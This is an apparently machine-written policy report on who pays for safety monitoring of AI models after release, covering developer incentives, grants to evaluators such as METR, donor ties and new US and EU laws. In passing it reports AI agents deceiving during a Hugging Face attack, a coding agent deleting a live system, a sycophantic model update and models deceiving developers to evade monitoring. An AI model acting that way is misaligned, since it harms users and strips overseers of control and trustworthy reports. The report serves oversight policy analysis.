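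Gan's results also suggest a good reason to spend early. Safety knowledge gained now reduces danger later, so when the computing for safety research is taken from customers, the model's baseline case puts more of that research towards the start. This reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under milder assumptions. The result covers research over a whole period of rapid AI progress and does not directly apply to the budget for one product. But some testing before release has a similar lasting benefit, because a flaw fixed before launch does not harm any users. A budget weighted towards the launch is therefore not proof of neglect, though developers may weight it more heavily than the risks justify.

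### Who bears the harm

These pressures would matter less if developers paid for all the damage their released models cause. Much of that damage falls on other people, such as the victim of a fraud committed using a model, or a job applicant whom a flawed model scored too low. Neither has a contract with the developer, and the applicant may never know that a model was involved.

Suppose a released model has a 4% chance each year of causing $2 billion in harm, and monitoring that costs $20 million a year would reduce the chance to 1%. The developer would bear a tenth of any harm through lawsuits, lost sales and repairs.

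| Per year | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without monitoring | $80 million | $8 million |
| Expected harm with monitoring | $20 million | $2 million |
| Expected saving | $60 million | $6 million |
| Cost of monitoring | $20 million | $20 million |
| Gain or loss | $40 million gain | $14 million loss |

Monitoring is worthwhile for society because it costs $20 million and prevents $60 million of harm, but a developer that cares only about its own costs does not buy it. The developer would have to bear at least a third of that harm to break even. Better technology at the same price would not help much, since even a system that removed all the risk would save the developer only $8 million.

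A developer can buy some monitoring without buying all of it. Suppose the first $3 million pays for basic filters that reduce the risk from 4% to 2%, and another $17 million pays for investigators and analysts who reduce it to 1%. The filters save the developer $4 million in expected losses, so it buys them. The investigators and analysts would save society $20 million but the developer only $2 million, so it doesn't hire them. The developer could honestly tell the public that it has a real monitoring programme while spending far too little on it.

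Nobody has measured what share of the harm a frontier developer bears, and the share must vary greatly between kinds of harm. To win damages, a victim would have to notice the harm, trace it to a particular model and persuade a court that the developer was at fault. The largest companies usually have the money to pay. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could survive a $2 billion judgment. A small developer could go bankrupt before the victims had recovered their losses.

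Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This imbalance is weak evidence of the company's priorities, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. But it means the most detailed public document about Anthropic's risks is organised around what could reduce the value of its shares.

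A developer that ignores outsiders' losses should underfund safety work both before and after release, since both protect outsiders. The attention around a launch probably explains why budgets favour it. Journalists, customers and governments examine a new model in its first weeks, and they can easily connect an embarrassing failure with its developer. The developer therefore bears a larger share of the losses from a bad launch than from a harm that emerges slowly 18 months later. If this is right, the imbalance should be smallest for old models that remain famous and largest for those that few people still write about, but nobody has tested that prediction.

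### Reasons to pay anyway

Developers do spend money on monitoring, partly for ordinary business reasons. Fraud costs them money because people with stolen cards or fake accounts use computing that nobody pays for. Some harms lead to lawsuits. A model that behaves badly in public also drives users away, which helps explain why OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days.

Large customers add to the pressure. According to the Indian Express, more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so losing one also meant losing a lot of expected growth. The Los Angeles Times reports that two customers without long-term contracts accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's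 chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. In its draft prospectus, the company similarly told investors that "the market will reward" safe AI.

These motives could change the decision in the example above. If the $20 million monitoring system also prevented $15 million a year in fraud and lost business, the developer's total saving would be $21 million, so it would buy the system. Society would get the full reduction in risk even though the developer was mainly protecting its own income.

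A company may also care about outsiders for their own sake. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. A special share gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could choose to spend more on safety than other investors would like. The hypothetical developer would buy the monitoring if it valued each dollar of outsiders' losses at about 26 cents. That standard doesn't seem impossible for a company with a public mission, but the legal duty to balance interests doesn't set a number. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed the training of a powerful new model over security concerns, so it has made a real sacrifice for caution at least once. However, thezvi reads the filing as playing down the company's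 willingness to make such sacrifices.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is the clearest recent case of a developer spending more after something went wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company expanded its monitoring and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI did not simply wait for a regulator to force it to act, but the spending followed a public embarrassment, and most of it went towards controlling research systems and a model that had not yet reached customers.

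Anthropic has also disclosed a good deal about how it monitors its own agents. About 30,000 were working at once on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reviews the records afterwards and sends around 50 high-priority cases a week to people. The incentive to monitor is strong here because the agents work on Anthropic's own systems, and the company would be among the first victims of a serious failure.

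Monitoring may also become a condition of building the next model. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If he is right, developers will pay for better monitoring to keep training. Some of the tools would probably be useful for older models too, but the money would still go first to the newest systems, because developers need permission, from themselves or from others, to continue work on those.

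Taken together, these motives give good coverage of account fraud, attacks on the developer's own systems, faults that paying customers notice, and misuse dramatic enough to make the news. They are much weaker for several other tasks:

- studying slow harms, such as effects on users' mental health
- finding people who were harmed but never used the product
- re-testing older models that bring in little revenue
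- investigating near misses that nobody outside has heard about
- telling rivals about a flaw that their models may share

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a filing in which Anthropic says the effects of regular AI use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". Research on these effects could take years and might produce bad news for the company that paid for it. Anthropic also warns in the filing that discovering a capability after release could force it to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". A developer that searches harder for such problems will probably find more of them and then have to pay to fix them. This gives it some reason not to look too closely, although waiting for an outsider to find the problem can cost more.

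Large customers can even discourage safety work after release. To investigate misuse, a developer needs records of users' prompts and the model's answers, but many businesses would prefer it to keep none of theirs. thezvi lists problems over data retention with Fable among the possible reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. A customer may want a reliable, secure model for its staff but not want the developer to monitor how they use it.

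### Testing times, departures and layoffs

Testers often have little time before a launch, which suggests that launches don't get all the money and attention. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, after allowing several months for earlier ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) also cites reports of very short deadlines for outside evaluators, which make it hard to reach a confident judgement. It adds that developers largely control what gets tested, who pays and what the public sees.

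A launch may get more people and computing than later safety work and still get too little time for testing, because the company wants the product on sale. The company then puts speed ahead of safety before the release as well as after it. Any testing left unfinished has to wait until after the release, when many of the testers are already working on the next model.

Staff departures are a more ambiguous sign. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Sharma wrote about how hard it is to make sure an organisation's principles guide its actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that month over its advertising plans. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned and called for a change of culture across the industry. thezvi reports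 in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that week. In 2024 it had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems.

None of the stated reasons was that money had moved from old models to new ones. Robinson's job was tied to launches, so launch work loses experienced people too. But departures probably do more damage to older models. A new team has to study the next model from scratch anyway, while the reasons for a filter setting on last year's model may exist mainly in the memory of the person who chose it.

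Social media companies offer a precedent for cutting continuing safety work to save money. Their trust and safety teams remove abuse, fraud and illegal material from services that are already running, so the work has no launch to justify it. Twitter, now X, cut about half its staff in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought it. The company later told Australia's online safety regulator that by May 2023 it had 30% fewer trust and safety staff worldwide and 80% fewer safety engineers. Meta and Twitch, which Amazon owns, also reduced related teams in layoffs around that time.

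Some cuts to trust and safety were part of wider layoffs. Musk said Twitter's whole workforce had shrunk by about 80%, roughly the same proportion as its safety engineers. But cutting staff doesn't reduce the amount of abuse on a platform, and the engineers Twitter lost had built the tools for finding it. Musk also said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Some advertisers had left because of the content next to their advertisements, so large customers did punish the company, but only after it had made the cuts.

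Frontier AI developers have not yet faced that kind of pressure. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, and a company growing that fast can hire for the next launch without dismissing the people who look after models already released. It has also committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing over the coming decade, and it must pay much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. If growth stalled, it would still owe that money, and monitoring staff would be among the costs it could cut.

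## What can grants pay for, and for how long?

Donors can pay for some of the safety work that developers postpone or cut. They do this mainly by funding outside evaluators, which test developers' models or review their safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for regular audits of AI companies, describes the field as growing but still limited to a few specialised private groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and a few government agencies. CNBC (2026) reports that most evaluators are nonprofits, so their work after a release depends heavily on what their donors agree to fund.

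Grants already play only a small part in testing before release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) identified the organisations behind 519 evaluations cited in 75 reports that developers published about their models. The developers had done 68% of them themselves. Nobody seems to have similarly counted the evaluations done after release.

A grant can pay for salaries, computing, incident records and experiments on any model the public can use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests, done without company involvement in early 2025, of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But a grant can't buy access to a developer's logs or internal monitoring. METR has sometimes had such access because the companies agreed to it. According to METR's *Updates*, a staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor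 its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI followed later that year.

### From application to renewal

An evaluator usually applies for a grant by sending a funder a plan and a budget. The funder's grantmakers, the staff who decide or recommend where the money goes, examine both and may ask for changes. If the funder approves, an agreement sets out the amount, the purpose and any end date. The evaluator then hires people, does the work, reports back and asks for more money. METR's reports to its donors cover three or four months at a time and describe findings, new staff and plans that still need money.

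Few people process these requests. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, cites a review that found only a few dozen grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide, many of them junior. Some donors therefore rely on intermediaries, which pool gifts from many people or recommend recipients to wealthy individuals.

The terms of a grant affect monitoring as much as its size does. A restricted grant pays for a named project, usually until a set date, while general support can go towards anything within the charity's mission. If someone discovers a flaw in a year-old model, an evaluator with general support can assign staff to it right away. An evaluator with a restricted grant for testing new models has to ask the donor first or find other money.

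A multi-year commitment is a promise to pay over several years, sometimes with conditions on each payment, and it can be restricted or general. An endowment is money that a charity invests permanently to fund its work from the returns. An evaluator that drew 4% a year would need an endowment of about $206 million to cover METR's 2024 spending of $8.2 million. None of the evaluators discussed here appears to have one.

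### What donors have paid for

METR's largest early award was for work before release. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised through TED, committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and RAND, a research institute. About $17 million was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). RAND (2024) said the project would develop tools for evaluating AI systems "prior to release" and test each new generation of frontier models. The donors focused on the launch much as the developers did, although methods for measuring dangerous abilities can also be used on released models.

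METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, which made up 99.7% of its revenue, and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax figures in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate of spending.

In late 2025, METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main programmes could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. One of them studies how well automated monitors detect bad behaviour by AI. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times the roughly $15 million it had estimated for the three programmes.

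METR took six months to raise the $71 million. It doesn't say how long the money has to last or when donors will pay it, so the total isn't directly comparable with the $13.6 million in contributions for 2024. The planned uses include work that continues after a release, such as evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

The budget of a smaller evaluator suggests how far such a sum could go. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of frontier developers, launched in January 2026 with $7.5 million of a $13 million target. The full $13 million was to support 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year including overheads. At that rate, $7.5 million would support all 14 for about 14 months, or eight people for the full two years. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If its costs per person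 were similar to AVERI's, $71 million would support 50 people for about three years, or 100 people for a year and a half.

METR has also shifted its focus away from model launches. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of risks from the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For risks from models that act against human intentions, METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. Periodic assessments need a permanent team, which is hard to build with grants restricted to individual tests.

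Other donors have paid for work with a deadline. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, made five grants worth about $1.16 million in the first half of 2026. Two funded research on whether AI models manipulate people, which the EU's AI Office needed before August 2, when it gained powers to enforce rules on frontier models. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to the research group FAR.AI to develop tests and a $200,000 grant to Apart Research to run a six-month task force.

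In earlier outside testing, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked for the same thing directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A short project can produce such a result, but somebody has to repeat the test when Google updates the model. Similarly, the grants funded evidence for the August deadline, when the AI Office could start enforcing the rules, but the Office will need fresh evidence for as long as it enforces them.

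### How long the money lasts

None of the main AI safety funders appears to publish a typical grant length, but some recipients list their awards by date, which shows how often they receive money. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds difficult tests for models, gives an unusually full list in *Funders*. Epoch AI's main donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The table leaves out one small general award of about $189,000 in February 2023.

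| Award of general support | Amount | Months since the previous award in the table |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1.96 million | n/a |
| April 2023 | $6.92 million | 10 |
| April 2024 | $4.13 million | 12 |
| April 2025 | $8.50 million | 12 |
| October 2026 | $22.73 million | 18 |

Roughly yearly awards are consistent with 12-month grants, but a donor can also add money before the last award runs out. The October 2026 award is large enough that it may cover several years. The amounts also vary a good deal. The 2024 award was 40% smaller than the one before it, and an evaluator that had hired expecting steady growth would have had to cover the shortfall from other sources. Restricted grants can be yearly too. Sentinel Bio, another funder, gave Epoch AI $80,000 in September 2024 and $85,000 in September 2025 to track AI models used in biology.

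A yearly grant cycle is a poor fit for models that stay in service for two years. Suppose an evaluator receives a 12-month grant to monitor one model from the day of its release. It spends the first three months hiring. In the last three months, nobody knows whether the donor will renew, so staff write applications and look for other jobs. That leaves six months of full monitoring. These figures, like those for the alternatives below, are invented to show how much the length of a grant can matter.

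| Funding for a model in use for 24 months | Months of full monitoring | Share of the model's time in use |
|---|---|---|
| One 12-month grant, not renewed | 6 | 25% |
| Two 12-month grants, with new staff hired for the second | 12 | 50% |
| Two 12-month grants, with the same staff throughout | 15 | 63% |
| One 24-month grant | 18 | 75% |

The last three cases have the same number of funded months, so the difference between 12 and 18 months of monitoring comes entirely from hiring and uncertainty about renewal. A three-year commitment made six months before the release would cover the model's whole time in use, because hiring would be finished by the release and doubts about renewal would begin after the model had been retired.

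Hiring may take longer than three months. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider the organisation was struggling to find enough researchers despite having raised substantial funds. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 at the time. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explains that recruitment depends partly on fundraising because METR competes with AI companies for the same people. A candidate with an offer from a developer has good reason to refuse a job that might end in nine months.

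Reserves can carry an organisation through a gap between grants. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, saw its annual revenue fall from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats as evidence of fragile funding. However, ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows that Redwood spent $2.92 million in 2024 and still had $6.56 million in assets, enough for more than two further years at that rate. The $10 million could also have been intended for several years, because US charities generally record a firm multi-year pledge as revenue when the donor makes it. Redwood was still working in 2026, when one of its researchers helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

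Redwood stayed open through a year without revenue because it had money left from earlier years. A new evaluator with a single restricted grant has no such reserves, and it may not be allowed to save what it doesn't spend.

### The case for short grants

Funders have good reasons not to commit money for years at a time. A new organisation may turn out to be bad at its work, and a donor who has promised it three years of support can't easily move the money to a better one. The field also changes quickly. METR's best-known measurement estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. Most of the tasks it used took human contractors eight hours or less, and by late 2025 frontier models could finish many of them, so METR was building longer ones. A three-year grant restricted to the original tasks would have ended up funding a test that could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

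That is a strong argument against long restricted grants but a weak one against long general support, which would have let METR change its tests without asking its donors. A donor can also keep some control over a multi-year commitment by reviewing the work each year and giving, say, six months' notice before ending support. Staff would then know that a bad review would not mean losing their jobs the following month.

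The failure of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation, illustrates the case both for and against longer grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises the founder's account of why it failed, published in May 2026. Coefficient Giving had declined a request for $1 million, and six-month grant cycles, with no contact from the funder in between, had left the founder living on personal savings. But frontier developers had also released features similar to Coordinal's safety tools, so a longer grant might have kept paying for something that people no longer needed. The lack of contact is harder to defend, because a funder can't identify weak work without looking at it.

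Short grants suit a single experiment, or an evaluator that nobody has tried before. They suit monitoring less well, since much of its value comes from comparing a model's behaviour this month with its behaviour a year ago. If a new team takes over with different methods, that comparison may be lost even if total funding stays the same.

It can also be hard to find an organisation to run permanent work. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that helps about 130 organisations share information and respond together to events such as a major model release. Future Matters had taken over two of its coordination groups from organisations that could not sustain them. Many groups benefited from the work, but none had a strong enough reason to pay for it alone.

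### Few donors, with ties to developers

Money for AI safety comes from a small number of sources. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Good Ventures, has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. The estimate covers AI safety as a whole, so it doesn't show how much went to evaluators. The essay also contradicts itself by later giving $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011, and it wrongly describes a pledge of up to $37.8 billion as roughly seven times that amount, when it would be more than 110 times.

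Evidence of concentration is better elsewhere. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that traceable money for outside evaluations came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Coefficient accounts for about 96% of Epoch AI's listed donations that have an amount. The list leaves out gifts below $70,000 and Epoch AI's contract income, including from work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it depends on Coefficient less than the percentage suggests. Still, losing Coefficient would probably force Epoch AI to shrink.

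Grant recipients can lose a large donor suddenly, however good their work is. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety groups lost about $32 million a year in grants, by the essay's estimate.

The second worry is donors' personal and financial ties to the companies being evaluated. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of what is now Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board.

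The essay found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had affected Coefficient's grants. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first among the companies it rates, but it has lowered Anthropic's score three times. These facts don't show that anyone has distorted a result. It would be harder to detect work that never starts because an evaluator chooses its questions with its donors in mind or because grantmakers prefer people they already know.

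Anthropic's growth could make the problem much larger. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, values at up to $37.8 billion. The post examines what happens when donations from an AI company's workforce become the main source of money for the organisations meant to oversee that company. This dependence would matter even if no one threatened an evaluator, because a critical report that lowered Anthropic's share price would also reduce how much donors at the company could give.

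METR has tried to avoid the conflict by refusing money from AI companies and any donation made by their employees or at their direction. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. While the co-founders still work at Anthropic, METR's policy would presumably rule out most of their pledge. Other evaluators may not be able to turn down that much money.

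Even METR uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates, as it did in the $400,000 Hugging Face investigation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators' relationship with developers as lopsided, and donations don't fully correct the imbalance. In September 2026, Anthropic said that METR and other nonprofits planned to pay for a trial of evaluators working inside the company with their own money, but Anthropic still had to agree to let them in.

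### A monitoring body that runs on donations

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for funding independent monitoring mainly through philanthropy. It proposes an international body that would look for signs of AI systems acting outside human control. The body would collect conversations that users have made public, follow incident databases and look for unexpected connections from AI systems to outside computers. The proposal is based on existing research and 14 interviews with experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and open-source investigation.

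The body would watch models in use, where Bollinger and colleagues expect failures that laboratory tests miss. They give the example of an Amazon coding agent that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

Bollinger and colleagues prefer foundations to companies because the monitor has to be free to criticise developers, and to individual governments because it has to watch systems at home as well as abroad. Foundations can also plan beyond the next election. They suggest a budget of about $50 million for the first two to three years, or $17 million to $25 million a year. At AVERI's planned cost per person, that would support roughly 36 to 54 people. Bollinger and colleagues say the $50 million is in line with what comparable organisations have needed, but they don't provide a detailed budget.

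Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that foundation funding has weaknesses. Foundations do not answer to voters, and their views about AI risk could influence what the monitor looks for. They can also change their priorities faster than a country changes its government. Much of the available money comes from the United States, and a good deal of the rest from Britain, so the monitor might neglect problems that matter more elsewhere. Bollinger and colleagues want limits on the share that any one donor or region may provide, and they want company money that passes through an intermediary foundation treated as cautiously as a direct payment.

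Those limits would make the money harder to raise. If no donor could provide more than a quarter of the $50 million, the body would need at least four donors. If it had only four and one left, the other three could not make up the loss without breaking the rule. If American donors could provide no more than half, at least $25 million would have to come from other countries. A cap strict enough to keep the body independent could make it too small to do its job, but a looser one would leave its funding as concentrated as Epoch AI's is now.

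Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* is less hopeful about donations, arguing that they are too unpredictable and too small to support a robust system of outside assessment. METR's $71 million weakens the objection about size, at least for the best-known evaluators. Unpredictability is still a problem for the proposed monitor. $50 million would pay to set it up, but Bollinger and colleagues don't say who would guarantee its budget in the fourth year.

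More money would not solve the access problem either. Bollinger and colleagues expect that only regulation will give wide access to the private records of developers and cloud companies. They also want several governments to help fund the monitor through international bodies, so that it does not depend entirely on foundations or any one state.

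## What do governments require after release, and what do they fund?

A government, unlike a donor, can order a developer to monitor its models and open its records. The laws passed so far mostly require developers to publish a report when a model comes out and to notify the authorities promptly if something goes badly wrong. They require much less in the period between, when most monitoring has to happen.

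| Law or bill | Main duties after release | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Manage systemic risks; report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | The developer | In force; enforcement began in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Report critical incidents within 15 days; review the safety framework yearly | The developer, for its own compliance | In force since January 2026 |
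| New York RAISE Act | Report critical incidents within 72 hours; review the framework yearly | The developer, plus a share of the state office's costs | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | The developer, plus the auditor's bill and a share of the state's costs | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | None for developers | Whoever hires the verifier, which may be the developer | Signed in September 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
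| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | For the largest developers, an outside assessment at least every six months | The developer | Introduced in July 2026 and sent to committee |

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places the broadest duties on developers of models already in use. The duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then.

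A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious damage to someone's health. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

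Signatories also agree to monitor their models after release and to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to them. While a model is among their most capable on the market, they must update its risk report at least every six months, with some exceptions. This is closer to a regular check on a released model than what the American state laws require. But the duty to update may end once a stronger model replaces it, even if millions of people still use the old one. A new model can arrive in less than six months, as when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 three months after Fable 5.

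Signatories to the Code also promise to give the people who manage systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, though the Code doesn't say how much. No other law or bill in the table comes as close to requiring a safety budget, but a regulator would have trouble enforcing the promise without knowing what developers spend now. The Act carries a stronger threat, since it lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million.

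The EU also lets independent experts warn the European Commission about models in use. A scientific panel of 60 such experts began its term on June 1, 2026, The Next Web reports. If the panel finds that a model presents a concrete risk at EU level, it can issue an alert that allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. These arrangements do not establish who would pay for the computing in a large investigation.

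### Three state laws with similar wording

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their text. They cover models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Under California's law, the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the company must review it at least once a year. New York and Illinois have the same rules.

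Some monitoring is therefore compulsory, but the developer decides how much. If it commits in its framework to monitoring every model still in service, it must do so, but a vaguer commitment requires less. The developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Unless it arranges another schedule, a large developer must under these laws send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The laws do not require such summaries for customers' use. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, but it describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A change such as the line Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 would probably not count as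 substantial.

The duty to report incidents is firmer, although the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

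A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o would have fallen far short of this threshold, as would a hiring tool that rejected thousands of qualified applicants, or slow damage to users' mental health. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. It injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' deception met the fourth test, which excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it.

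California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A 72-hour deadline is hard to meet without people on call who can find the right logs over a weekend, so the rule should lead companies to add some staff. However, the deadlines apply only after a company learns of an incident, and none of the three laws sets a minimum level of monitoring.

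New York and Illinois also charge developers a user fee, which is a payment by a regulated company towards the cost of its own supervision. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's financial regulator and divides the office's operating expenses among the large developers. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the office can make its own rules, which California's agency mostly cannot do. The office might eventually use this power to specify what the duties mean for models already in use.

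Illinois bases each developer's share on estimated costs for the current year and adds any deficit from earlier years. If its agency expected to spend $5 million but spent $6 million because of many incidents, developers would cover the extra $1 million later. Both fees pay for administering the law, mainly handling reports and keeping a register of developers. Neither law directs the money to testing models.

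### What the Illinois audit can catch

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires outside audits, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a vote of 110 to 0 for the Illinois bill in the state House.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require it to read them on the premises or take no notes.

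The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the auditor's job as checking compliance and internal controls.

An audit of this kind could expose a company that promised to re-test its older models and then moved the testers to the next launch. But it would not assess whether the promise was adequate, so a developer that promised little and kept its promise could pass even if it barely monitored an old model.

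The audits will also come too late for many current models. A developer could hire its first auditor near the end of 2028. A model that came out in December 2026 and lasted 14 months, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, would have retired by February 2028. Later models should benefit, because the audits repeat every year whether or not the company releases a new model.

The penalties are small next to the cost of serious monitoring. Illinois and New York can each fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the hypothetical developer described earlier, investigators and analysts cost $17 million a year but saved only $2 million. Even if its framework required them, hiring them would make financial sense only if the expected fines for not doing so exceeded $15 million a year, so a certain $1 million fine would not be enough. Fines for several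 violations could add up to that, and a company might fear the publicity more than the fine.

### Verifiers that nobody has to hire

California's SB 813 tries to improve the supply of auditors instead of requiring developers to use them. It lets the state designate AI auditors as competent to assess an AI system's risks, and calls these auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, describes the framework as voluntary.

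The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for designating them, and procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. News reports and some research papers have treated that date as the deadline for certifying the first IVOs, but the first designations could come later. Under an explicit provision of the law, developers never have to hire an IVO.

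A company might still want an audit under a recognised standard. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is relevant evidence, although it does not decide the case. An insurer or a large customer could also ask for one. These incentives seem strongest for products that hospitals or banks buy, and weakest for an old, cheap model that many people use but no major customer asks about.

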